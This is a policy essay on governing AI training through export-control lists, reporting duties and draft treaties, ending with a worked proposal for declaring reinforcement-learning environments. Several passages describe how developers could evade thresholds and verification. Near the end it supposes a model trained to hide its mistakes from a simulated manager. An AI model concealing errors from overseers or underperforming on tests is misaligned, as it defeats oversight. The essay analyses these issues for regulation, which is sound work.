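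A fixed threshold covers more models as the field grows. According to Rong, three Chinese models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0) already exceed 2 trillion parameters. If officials never raise the threshold, it will eventually apply to ordinary products, as the old key-length limits on encryption did. The spokesperson promised that the ministries would promptly remove technologies that are no longer advanced, but gave no schedule for reviewing them.

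The ranking threshold changes as better models are released, as did the American exemption for models weaker than the best open one. A model that ranks eighth in October drops to eleventh if three better models appear by January, and is no longer restricted on this ground. But any one of the three conditions is enough to restrict a model, so the ranking matters only for models below both fixed thresholds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be one such model. Rong reports that it has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten.

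A ranking is harder to apply than a numerical threshold. Someone must decide which evaluations are mainstream and how to combine their results. An exporter negotiating a sale cannot know for sure whether the model will be controlled on the day of delivery, because that depends on what competitors release in the meantime. The exporter might also keep a strong model out of public evaluations.

The more basic problem is that a rank measures a model's lead over others and is a poor measure of its danger. If 15 models could all help someone attack a power grid, at least five of them would fall outside the top ten. This matters less if the list is meant to protect a commercial or strategic lead, which is probably part of China's purpose. A safety regulator would have more reason to avoid rankings, and would struggle to rank private training environments anyway because no public evaluation compares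 them.

### Measuring an agent

For agents, the draft's criteria combine a system's scale with its performance. According to Rong, agent technology is restricted if it meets the conditions in any one of the three rows of this table. Token Runner gives the same figures for scale.

| Ability | Scale | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | At least 80 percent accuracy in breaking it down, and 90 percent success on subtasks |
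| Cooperation | At least 60 agents working at once | At most twice the time a single agent takes, and at least 85 percent consistency |
| Tool use | At least 200 third-party tools | At least 90 percent accuracy in choosing tools, and 90 percent success when combining three or more kinds |

A separate test covers agents that make fast decisions in changing conditions, and an agent must meet all of its criteria. The agent must plan at least 20 steps deep or run at least ten agents at once. It must also control at least ten units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat 90 percent of humans on standard game benchmarks. Rong reads this as a control on military technology that could also affect the programs NetEase and Tencent built to play strategy games. The companies could still sell the games abroad, but could not freely transfer the decision-making technology behind them.

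An agent could meet the planning threshold and still fail at most long tasks. If it succeeds at each subtask 90 percent of the time, failures are independent and any one failure ruins the plan, it completes a plan of 20 subtasks only about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). To complete 90 percent of such plans, it would need to succeed at about 99.5 percent of subtasks. Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, so the gap between subtask and plan success rates is smaller in practice.

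A subtask also has no natural size. When an agent repairs a program, one engineer might count reading the file, editing it and running the tests as three subtasks, and another might count them as one. The agent's plans would seem much shorter under the second count, and the agent might fall outside the control.

Success rates depend on the test, and the thresholds as reported are not tied to a particular one. An exporter that wants to avoid a licence would prefer a score of 89 percent to 91 and could get it by choosing slightly harder tasks. Scores also vary by chance. On a test of 100 subtasks, an agent with a true success rate of 88 percent would score 90 or more about a third of the time. A regulator would therefore have to choose the tasks itself, use many of them, and keep them secret so that developers could not train an agent to do badly on them.

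The thresholds for tools and cooperating agents are easier to check but easier to avoid. A company could ship its product with 199 tools and let the customer connect another, or limit it to 59 agents and let the customer remove the limit. A rule would have to cover what the system can support after ordinary changes, and officials would have to decide which changes count as ordinary.

Existing agents may already exceed the thresholds. Rong expects that workplace agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu could fall under the first set if the companies transfer them abroad or install them on foreign servers. These are commercial products, so the control may soon cover a large share of the market.

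A regulator would have to build or borrow training environments to test agents against thresholds like these, and update the environments as agents improved.

### Control by training data and by purpose

Some entries depend on a model's training data. China would prohibit the export of large models trained on its "core data" and offered as a service. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes core data as "national key sensitive data". According to the post that Stan describes, China would also restrict models of any size trained on a second category, "important data".

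No test of the finished model could reliably settle whether the data entries apply, so officials would need the developer's training records. The AI entries that Rong and Token Runner set out don't include environments or simulators. They do include some training software, because the entries on computing clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator chips cover methods for keeping a training run going when hardware fails. The data entries come closest to covering training environments, and they show that a government is willing to control a model because of how a developer trained it. A similar rule could control an agent because it trained in a listed environment.

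The draft also adds a purpose clause to the agent thresholds. It would prohibit exports of agents that reach the high-performance level and are built only or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. The ban would not cover a simple office assistant for a ministry or a powerful agent built for online shops, though the shop agent would still need a licence. Requiring both conditions makes the ban narrower than a purpose clause alone, and means officials don't have to argue about the intended use of weak products.

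Two cybersecurity entries may cause more trouble. The ministries would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. Security researchers could raise the same objections they raised to the 2013 Wassenaar entry.

### Published models and remote access

The controls do not cover technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Rong, a journalist, concludes that this exempts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full weights are on Hugging Face under a permissive licence, and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. The ministry has not named any model that the list would cover.

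New open-source releases are treated less generously and would need an automatic licence, which the spokesperson described as letting companies export more or less as soon as they file. Until the list is final, companies register instead, as MiniMax did for its open-source releases. Unlike the Wassenaar exemption, China's rule would require a company to file before it publishes. The same approach would work for training environments, because a laboratory could publish an environment freely but would still have to declare it.

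The other large exemption covers remote use. The spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Under the draft, a bank in Brazil could use ERNIE 5.0 without a licence through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets the bank's own software send requests to the model. Installing the model on the bank's servers would require a licence. The developer could get an automatic licence to put the model on its own cloud servers in Brazil, because it would keep control of the files.

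Commerce Secretary Lutnick took the opposite position in the June letter to Anthropic. China's position is easier to apply and lets its companies keep their foreign customers. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models before the company registered.

The exemption also covers "lightweight" versions of restricted models that run on a customer's own device. This fits the spokesperson's test poorly, since the files leave China. Presumably these versions are exempt because a model small enough for a phone retains little of the original's ability, but companies will need a numerical threshold for "lightweight" before they can rely on the exemption.

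### Reactions and the wait for a final list

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June 2026, before the draft, that involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Officials discussed options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. For models, the draft is nearer the lighter end because it includes automatic licences and exempts remote use. The companies stood to benefit from that result, but they also knew better than the officials what the thresholds would cover.

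The spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) treats it as a move in China's competition with Washington. Both descriptions can be true, since China has revised the catalogue several times since 2001 but had good reason to choose AI this time. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), warned that the United States might respond with its own restrictions.

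Lawyers and consultants paid more attention to the registration duty. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed that the duty applied immediately, even to exports in progress. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, said it covered cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers.

The ministries had published no final list by 28 October, according to Token Runner, and none appears to have followed by early December. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports that an earlier draft revision of the catalogue, on gallium extraction and battery materials, became binding after public consultation. The AI entries will probably become binding too, but the ministries specifically asked for comments on the thresholds, so those may change.

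## What AI laws and draft treaties already ask developers to declare

Outside export control, a few laws require developers to tell a government about the models they train, and several draft agreements would require much more. Nearly all of them use training compute to decide who must report. None explicitly requires developers to report training environments, and those that mention reinforcement learning mostly do so to count its compute toward the training total.

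### The American duty of 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry.

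A company had to describe its training activities and how it protected them, say who held the model's weights, and hand over the results of safety tests. These tests included whether the model could help make biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself. The government would have learned a good deal about what a finished model could do, but the company did not have to describe the tasks used to train it. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and capacity.

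As far as outsiders knew, no model had crossed the main threshold when the order came out. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports that would also cover training planned for the next six months, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no general federal duty to report training appears to have replaced it. The government did not publish the reports, so their usefulness is hard to judge.

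### Europe's notification and documentation form

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will, so a notification can arrive before training ends. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules for such models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025).

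The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers calculate compute from the model's size and training data or from chip use. The second method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days. The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30 percent.

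The counting rules affect reinforcement learning, although they do not mention it. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. By the same logic, the computing used for a model's failed attempts at a task also counts. But developers do not have to count the computing used to train a reward model, which can serve as a grader, or the computing used to train the parent model in distillation. A developer could therefore distil a heavily trained agent into a second model and leave the agent's training out of the second model's total, though the agent might need its own notification.

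Developers must also keep technical documentation. The European Union's *Annex XI* requires it to cover training methods, data, compute and "what the model is designed to optimise for". In reinforcement learning, a model is optimised for the grader's score, so a strict regulator could argue that the quoted phrase already covers graders.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* suggests a much looser reading of the EU AI Act. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. The form allows about 400 words for the whole training process, and its sample answer describes two stages in a few sentences. Other entries cover where the data came from, how the developer selected it, training time and energy use, but none covers environments or graders.

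The laboratory in the earlier example, with 4,000 coding tasks and 30 office simulations, could probably fill in the form by saying that it used reinforcement learning on software and office work. It would also have to give the number of data points and say what it counts as one. For the coding tasks alone, it could truthfully answer 4,000 tasks, 256,000 attempts (at 64 per task) or 128 billion tokens (at 500,000 per attempt). Developers send these details to the Commission's AI Office only on request, and the office may ask only for what it strictly needs at the time.

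The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, another part of the Code, requires developers of models above the threshold to report more. By the time a model goes on the market, they must give the AI Office a report that includes a high-level description of the model's training method and data. They must also outline the "techniques and assets" they intend to use to develop the model further over the next six months. Training environments are arguably such assets, so this is the closest the European rules come to requiring developers to declare them in advance.

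The same report must describe the tasks used to test the model for dangerous abilities, explain how the developer scored them, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. The AI Office can therefore learn much more about a test environment than about a training environment, even if the developer uses the same software for both.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It mentions reinforcement learning only in the rule for adding up compute, which includes the original training and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

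Developers must publish a short report when they release such a model, covering matters such as its intended uses and the restrictions on it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. These larger developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This matters because a company may run a powerful agent for months without releasing it. All developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. None of these duties requires a developer to describe the tasks it trained a model on.

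New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That office could be well suited to receive declarations of training environments, though the law does not require any.

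### What the treaty proposals would add

The most complete declaration requirements appear in proposed international agreements that no government has adopted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it can be built safely.

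The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models beyond 10^23. A run above 10^22 but within these limits could begin only after the developer had reported it, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. Another version of the draft, *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more lenient because it lets the developer go ahead if officials do not respond within 30 days, though they can extend the deadline by giving notice.

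Scher and colleagues define a training run to include reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play or curriculum training". This definition would cover a system such as *SPADE*, in which one model writes environments for another. Their article on training does not mention environments, but a developer could hardly hand over all its training code without including the graders and much of the surrounding software.

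Under the draft, officials would approve a set of small changes before training starts, and the developer would report each one it made. This would suit a laboratory that occasionally repairs a faulty test, but revision would still be a problem for one whose designer model writes new tasks throughout the run.

The draft also restricts research that would significantly improve the training of general-purpose models or greatly reduce the compute they need. These restrictions might well cover a much better method of generating training environments. Officials would classify each line of research as prohibited or controlled, and governments would monitor the controlled work and make it available for review. The Additional Protocol for nuclear safeguards similarly covers research that involves no nuclear material, but it requires states only to declare the work.

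The research limits are meant to stop the compute thresholds from becoming obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After a little over four years at that rate, a developer could match a banned run of 10^24 operations with one of 10^22, which it would not have to report.

Two other proposals focus on verification and could serve many different rules. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that developers keep a transcript of every large training run, including the data, the settings and periodic copies of the weights. The transcript would show, among other things, what fraction of the training steps used reinforcement learning. In Shavit's example of a rule that combines several measures, a developer whose model had received more than a set amount of reinforcement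 learning on writing code could not train it beyond a set score on certain tests.

That example comes close to regulating agentic training directly. But a transcript might record the model's attempts and their scores without including the environment software that produced them.

Baker and colleagues propose that developers declare the models, data and code used in projects that run thousands of advanced chips for several months. Developers would preferably do this through technology that lets inspectors run agreed tests on these without seeing their contents.

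### How inspectors would check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks that correspond to correctness and completeness. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing was what the developer said it was, and that no large-scale computing went undeclared. The proposal describes six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features built into the chips, which could record what the chips do
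- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with re-running parts of the declared work
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies.

The first three need years of engineering before a government could rely on them against a determined cheat. Governments could use the last three fairly soon, though their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how well those people kept it secret. The last three may also be the most useful for training environments, because an employee can describe a set of tasks that leaves no distinctive trace in a power reading.

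Shavit works out the first method in detail. At random moments, a chip would save a copy of the model weights in its memory and record a digital fingerprint of that copy. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, collect the fingerprints and require the developer to match each one to a declared training transcript. They would then test whether the training described in the transcript could have produced those weights. A register of chip sales would keep the developer from hiding chips.

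Inspecting a sample of chips works well for detecting large training runs. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100 chips and uses about 3,800 of them for a month to carry out 10^25 operations. By Shavit's figures, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. They would need to examine about 24,000 a year for a run of 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly the size of GPT-3's training in 2020, because smaller runs use fewer chips and leave less evidence.

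The draft treaty would give governments 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities, and require them to update the register of these clusters at least every 90 days. Verification of its limits on research could include interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment, and having American and Chinese auditors work inside selected high-risk organisations.

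An embedded auditor would be more likely than a visiting inspector to notice an undeclared environment, since engineers discuss their tasks at work every day. But a company would have to let a foreign government's employee hear those discussions, and managed access would be hard to apply to someone who is always on site.

### Why they count compute

Compute is weak evidence of what a developer trained a model to do. Shavit points out that training a model for a beneficial purpose requires the same chips as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in their code and data.

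Agentic training might change the total only a little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, uses all of them on every token, and makes 64 attempts at each coding task, with 500,000 tokens per attempt. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six, so each task uses about 2.6 × 10^19 operations. The table shows how many such tasks it would take to reach each threshold through reinforcement learning alone.

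| Threshold | Operations | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting under the draft treaty | 10^22 | 390 |
| Ban on further training of existing models under the draft treaty | 10^23 | 3,900 |
| EU notification | 10^25 | 390,000 |
| California and New York | 10^26 | 3.9 million |

The invented declaration rule begins at 1,000 tasks, which would add about a quarter of 1 percent to a total of 10^25 operations. The EU allows developers' estimates to be off by more than 100 times that amount. A company that turned someone else's published model into an agent might not have to report at all, because the EU guidelines generally treat it as the developer of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 130,000 such tasks.

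A compute threshold can also cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to five to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, they warned that hundreds of models might cross 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them far from the most advanced. They suggested raising the threshold or adding measures of model ability.

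The case for using compute is that a regulator can measure it. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and two engineers with the same records should get similar answers. Compute also depends on expensive chips from a handful of manufacturers, so inspectors have something physical to find. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they settle for compute as "an available proxy".

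This argument gives good reason to use compute to decide who must report, but little reason to make it the main thing they report about training. Once a developer has crossed the threshold, a regulator can ask about its graders and tasks as easily as about its chips. Under the draft treaty, a compute figure already triggers the duty, and the developer must then hand over its code and data. A high threshold would still miss companies that do only a modest amount of agentic training on a published model. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but at 390 tasks it would also apply to many university laboratories.

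## How a list of training environments could be written

A law requiring developers to report on their tasks and graders would first have to define which environments it covered. Governments have described other controlled items by name, technical features, structure and purpose. No government is known to have used any of these methods for training environments, so the entries below are invented.

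Suppose a vendor sells LedgerRoom, a simulated accounts department. A model gets an email inbox, an accounting program and a bank's website, all fake. In a typical task it must find out why 12 invoices do not match the payments, write to the suppliers and correct the books. It can take up to 400 actions without human approval. A grader compares the final books with the correct ones.

### Four entries for one product

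The simplest entry names the product:

> LedgerRoom, version 3.2.

An entry that lists a program by name and version is unambiguous, and a developer can search its servers for the name in minutes. But the entry also applies to a college that uses the program to teach people bookkeeping, and to a laboratory that only tests finished models in it. It stops applying to the vendor's product as soon as a new version comes out. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the program's files, would go out of date even more easily, because moving one button changes it.

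Listing items by name works better for chemicals than for training environments. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) lists the poisons ricin and saxitoxin individually, and altering either molecule produces a different substance that may be much less toxic. An engineer can rename the LedgerRoom environment and change its colours, however, and the new files will train a model in exactly the same way.

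An entry could instead set cumulative technical conditions, as the American entry on satellite-image software did:

An entry on the list could cover software that does all of the following: (a) lets a model operate a terminal, a web browser or an office program; (b) lets the model take more than 100 actions in one attempt without human approval; (c) returns to a fixed starting state before each attempt; and (d) scores each attempt automatically.

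This covers version 3.3 and any rival product that works the same way. It also covers most tests of finished agents, including safety researchers' tests for dangerous behaviour, because a good test needs the same four features.

The vendor can avoid the entry by selling the grader as a separate product, so that neither part meets every condition, or by cutting each 400-action task into four stretches of 100 actions, each starting where the previous one ended. A model can also write one script that runs 200 commands, which the software might count as a single action. Adding "alone or together with other software" would cover the separate grader, but an ordinary web browser would then meet the entry whenever someone combined it with the other parts. The phrase "specially designed" would exclude the browser, but it would also bring in the uncertainty it has caused in the Wassenaar lists.

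A family entry would follow the chemical schedules and describe a structure with blanks:

> This entry covers any workspace in list A combined with any grader in list B, whatever the tasks, data or appearance, and whether one supplier or several provide the parts. A workspace in list A is a terminal, a web browser, an email account, an accounting system, a customer database, or several of these together. A grader in list B is a test suite, a comparison with a correct final state, or a model that judges the attempt.

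The five workspaces can appear alone or together in 31 ways, so with three graders the entry covers 93 combinations. Like the chemical schedules, the entry includes every combination unless the drafters exempt one. Renaming LedgerRoom, splitting its tasks or selling its grader separately does not change whether the entry covers it.

The family entry covers far too much, however. It includes online programming courses, which give people a terminal and run tests on their work. The drafters would have to exempt these courses, as the chemical negotiators exempted the insecticide fonofos. The entry also covers nearly every coding task, including those that train an assistant for close supervision. But it doesn't cover a simulated phone, because phones are not in list A. To close a similar gap in the chemical schedules, Costanzi and Koblentz recommend extending the single-compound Novichok entry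 to its whole family. A broad item such as "any simulated device" would close the gap here, but engineers would argue about what counted as a simulated device.

The last style is a purpose clause:

A list could cover any software that a developer uses, or intends to use, to train a model to pursue goals over many steps without human approval of each step.

Developers cannot get around this clause by editing the software, and it excludes the bookkeeping college. But read literally, it covers the operating system, the browser and every other ordinary program in the training run. People could also dispute the developer's intent. A laboratory might say it was training an assistant for accountants who would check each step, and an official would have trouble proving otherwise.

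The table assumes that a developer is using LedgerRoom to train an autonomous agent.

| Change | Named item | Technical conditions | Family | Purpose clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name, version number and colours | Misses it | Cover it | Covers it | Covers it |
| Grader sold separately | Misses it | Miss it | Covers it | Covers it |
| Tasks cut into stretches of 100 actions | Misses it | Miss it | Covers it | Covers it |
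| A simulated phone replaces the office programs | Misses it | Miss it | Misses it | Covers it |
| No edit, but the developer says people will approve each step | Covers it | Cover it | Covers it | Open to dispute |

A combination would probably work best. A developer would have to declare an environment if it both belonged to a listed family and was used by the developer to train a model. The second condition excludes the programming courses and the tests of finished models. It also depends on what the developer did, which training records can show, rather than on what the developer intended. The purpose clause could then cover workspaces that nobody had thought to list, with worked examples like those the IAEA wrote for nuclear research.

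One gap would remain, because a laboratory could use LedgerRoom as a test for a year and then start training in it without changing a file. The duty would begin when training started, but the software would contain no sign of the change.

### What to count

A threshold on the number of environments would be easy to evade. A developer with 1,000 containers, each holding one task, could merge them into a single program that loads one of the tasks at the start of each run. The number of environments would fall from 1,000 to one, but the training would be the same.

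Counting tasks prevents that trick, but developers can still count them differently. If LedgerRoom creates its tasks by combining 20 companies, 12 months and 50 kinds of bookkeeping error, a developer could report 12,000 tasks or one template. A task that takes two minutes would also count as much as one that takes two days. If a designer model writes tasks during training, the developer would learn the number only afterwards.

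Agent performance is closer to what a safety regulator cares about, and China's draft list shows that officials can express it in numbers. But performance is a property of the model rather than the environment, so the same copy of LedgerRoom might bring a weak model to a 30 percent success rate and a strong one to 95 percent. Because nobody knows the result until training is under way, a developer cannot use a performance threshold to determine in advance whether it must declare. Such a threshold would be more useful for deciding which declared projects to examine more closely.

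Training compute used in the environments is probably the best of these measures. It includes both the model's attempts and the learning from them, so longer tasks and repeated attempts count for more. Developers can estimate it beforehand, because they have to plan how many chips a run needs. The main difficulty is deciding what to add together.

### A developer with 1,000 environments

Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments and revises each of them every ten days, producing 36,500 versions a year. An annual declaration that listed only the current versions would include fewer than 3 percent of the year's versions, and ten days later none of the listed versions would be in use. Listing all 36,500 would be accurate but not much help. At ten minutes per version, an official would need about 6,100 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, to read one developer's declaration.

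Now suppose the developer uses 10^25 operations in these environments over the year, spread evenly, so that each environment receives 10^22. A threshold of 10^23 per environment covers none of them, although the total is 100 times higher than the threshold, while applying the same threshold to the total covers all 1,000. Counting each version as a separate environment would make the per-item threshold even weaker, since each version receives only about 2.7 × 10^20 operations.

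A per-environment figure is more useful when operations are divided unevenly among environments. If ten environments received half of the operations, each would get 5 × 10^23 operations and cross the threshold, while the other 990 would average about 5 × 10^21. A regulator could use the total to decide which developers must file, and the per-environment figure to decide which environments they must describe individually.

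The rule for unlisted chemicals, in Part IX of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, also has both kinds of limit, and a site that exceeds either one must declare. A site that makes only 40 tonnes of one fluorine compound must declare because it exceeds the 30-tonne limit for a single such compound, even though it is far below the 200-tonne aggregate limit. Britain still applies both limits every year, under the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for discrete organic chemicals (DOC) and PSF-chemicals* (2025).

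An equivalent rule might require a declaration from any developer that used more than 10^24 operations a year across all listed environments, or more than 10^22 in a family of special concern. Such families might include environments that train a model to break into computers or to direct other agents. The developer with 1,000 environments would exceed the aggregate limit tenfold. A small company that used 5 × 10^22 operations on simulated break-ins would also have to declare, even though its total would be a twentieth of the aggregate limit.

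The lower limit should apply to a whole family of environments, because environments are much easier to split than chemicals. A developer can divide one environment into ten in a few hours, whereas a company that makes 40 tonnes of one compound cannot turn it into two unrelated compounds of 20 tonnes each by relabelling it.

The rule should also add up spending across subsidiaries, cloud providers and any 12 consecutive months. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) cites a calculation that a developer could in theory hide a training run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations as 58 separate runs of 10^22. Ansari also notes that the meaning of "distinct model" becomes unclear when a developer keeps refining one prototype. A 12-month total per developer avoids the need to decide when one model ends and the next begins.

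Any compute limit the drafters chose would become outdated. According to Ansari, the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer at a tenth of the limit would reach it in about 20 months, so the rule would soon apply to many more companies than intended. More efficient training has the opposite effect, because it lets developers stay below the limit. The EU's AI Act lets officials change its compute threshold, but Ansari notes that it has no formula for doing so automatically. A formula could track growth in compute fairly well but could not easily track efficiency, which researchers can only estimate.

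### How quickly lists have changed

A list that changed as slowly as the chemical schedules would be many revisions behind this developer.

| Change | Time taken | Revisions to each environment in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar entry on intrusion software, from adoption to repair | 4 years | 146 |
| Novichok entries, from proposal to legal effect | Almost 20 months | About 59 |
| The same chemical procedure if no state objects | About 360 days | 36 |
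| Wassenaar changes of December 2024, until they applied in the EU | 345 days | 34 |
| British control-list regulations of November 2026, from Parliament to planned start | 28 days | 2 |
| China's registration duty of October 2026 | None | 0 |

The deadlines in *Article XV*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, add up to 360 days: 90 for the Executive Council's recommendation, 90 for objections and 180 before a change takes effect. Russia's objection to the Novichok proposal added about eight months.

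The list need not change every time an environment does. LedgerRoom might go through 36 revisions in a year and remain a simulated accounts department with the same kind of grader. This matters because every speed in the table except the Chinese and British ones looks far too slow for a ten-day cycle. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, and contrast this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose 1997 inspection procedures still largely work. If officials revised a list of broad families once a year, it could keep up with most of these changes, though it would sometimes be late.

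### Delegation, expiry dates and broader declarations

Legislators can speed up revision by delegating the technical details. Article XV of the chemical treaty does this by separating the lists from the main text. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference with no votes against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it, but changes to the chemical lists need neither step.

National governments can move faster. British ministers laid changes to the export control lists before Parliament on 3 November 2026 and planned to bring them into force on 1 December, according to a notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). Those 28 days exclude the time officials spent drafting. The EU delegates too, and it updates its dual-use list annually, according to Hogan Lovells. In the 2025 update, which carried over decisions from 2024, most of the delay came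 before the European Commission acted. The Commission adopted that update on 8 September and published it on 14 November, according to the University of Liège (2025). The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported the next update, which carried over decisions from 2025, on 14 September 2026.

Delegation would let officials gradually extend a narrow duty to much of the software industry without a new vote. A legislature could limit this risk by letting officials change families and thresholds but not penalties, inspection powers or the basic definition of agentic training.

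The law would also need to set out what developers must declare when the list changes. The chemical treaty has no explicit rule on what states must declare once new chemicals join the schedules, so the OPCW (2020) had to issue guidance after the Novichok amendment. A developer would need to know, for instance, whether to declare training that finished a month before that family of environments was listed.

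Expiry dates would remove entries that no longer served a purpose, and they suit entries with experimental wording. The United States used one for its entry on satellite-image software, but the entry appears to have lapsed before international talks on it had finished. A mandatory review would be safer for the main duty to declare. Part IX of the chemical treaty's Verification Annex required members to re-examine its rules at a later conference and left them in force in the meantime. A regulator could put expiry dates on individual thresholds, which go out of date quickly, and review dates on families of environments.

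To shorten a declaration of 36,500 versions, the developer would have to declare categories of environments and the process that produces them. Faster amendments and expiry dates would not make it shorter. Under the chemical rules, sites report unlisted chemicals in a similar way, giving their activities and a range for their output without naming every chemical they make.

The developer might sort its 1,000 environments into 12 families and file one entry for each. The entry that includes LedgerRoom could read:

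> The model being trained does bookkeeping in simulated offices, with email, accounting software and a bank website. It can take up to 400 actions without human approval. The grader rewards correct final books. The environment has between 1,000 and 10,000 tasks, and training on them uses between 10^23 and 10^24 operations this year. A language model writes new tasks each week, and the developer keeps those that the current model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time.

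Most revisions to the environment would leave this entry accurate, but the developer would file an update within, say, 30 days if it added a new workspace, doubled the number of unsupervised actions or changed what the grader rewarded. This approach would also suit a system such as *SPADE*, whose designer model writes environments during training, because the developer could describe the designer's instructions and the rules for accepting its environments before any existed.

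A list of categories can miss a small edit, even though such an edit can matter more than a thousand new tasks. Suppose an engineer adds a line to the grader that gives extra points when a simulated manager raises no questions. The model might learn to hide mistakes from the manager. The entry "Accounts work in simulated offices" would still be true, and the developer might not realise that it had to report the change. Categories make a declaration readable by leaving out details, including some that a regulator most needs.

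### Which precedents fit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a way to judge how far each precedent applies. Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapons technologies to explain why states managed to limit some and not others. They looked at how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely each technology is spread through armed forces and the economy.

States need closer inspection to catch cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. They are less willing to admit inspectors when the technology is widespread, because inspectors would see more secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems a "dead zone" for arms control. They place five technologies there, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology, and find almost no agreements on them. The exception is the Biological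 Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but nuclear work is fairly isolated from the rest of the economy, so inspectors learn little about anything else. Chemical weapons have a narrow military role, but the civilian chemical industry is widespread, and companies pushed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

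This approach needs some adaptation for training environments, because Vaynman and Volpe left means of production out of their study and an environment is a means of producing a model. The relevant distinction also changes, since a regulator would want to separate training for supervised assistants from training for autonomous agents. LedgerRoom could be used for either, so environments do badly on the first feature. They do better on the second in one respect, since a modest number of companies hold most of the custom environments. However, these environments imitate office software that almost every business uses, and they reveal what a laboratory plans to sell next.

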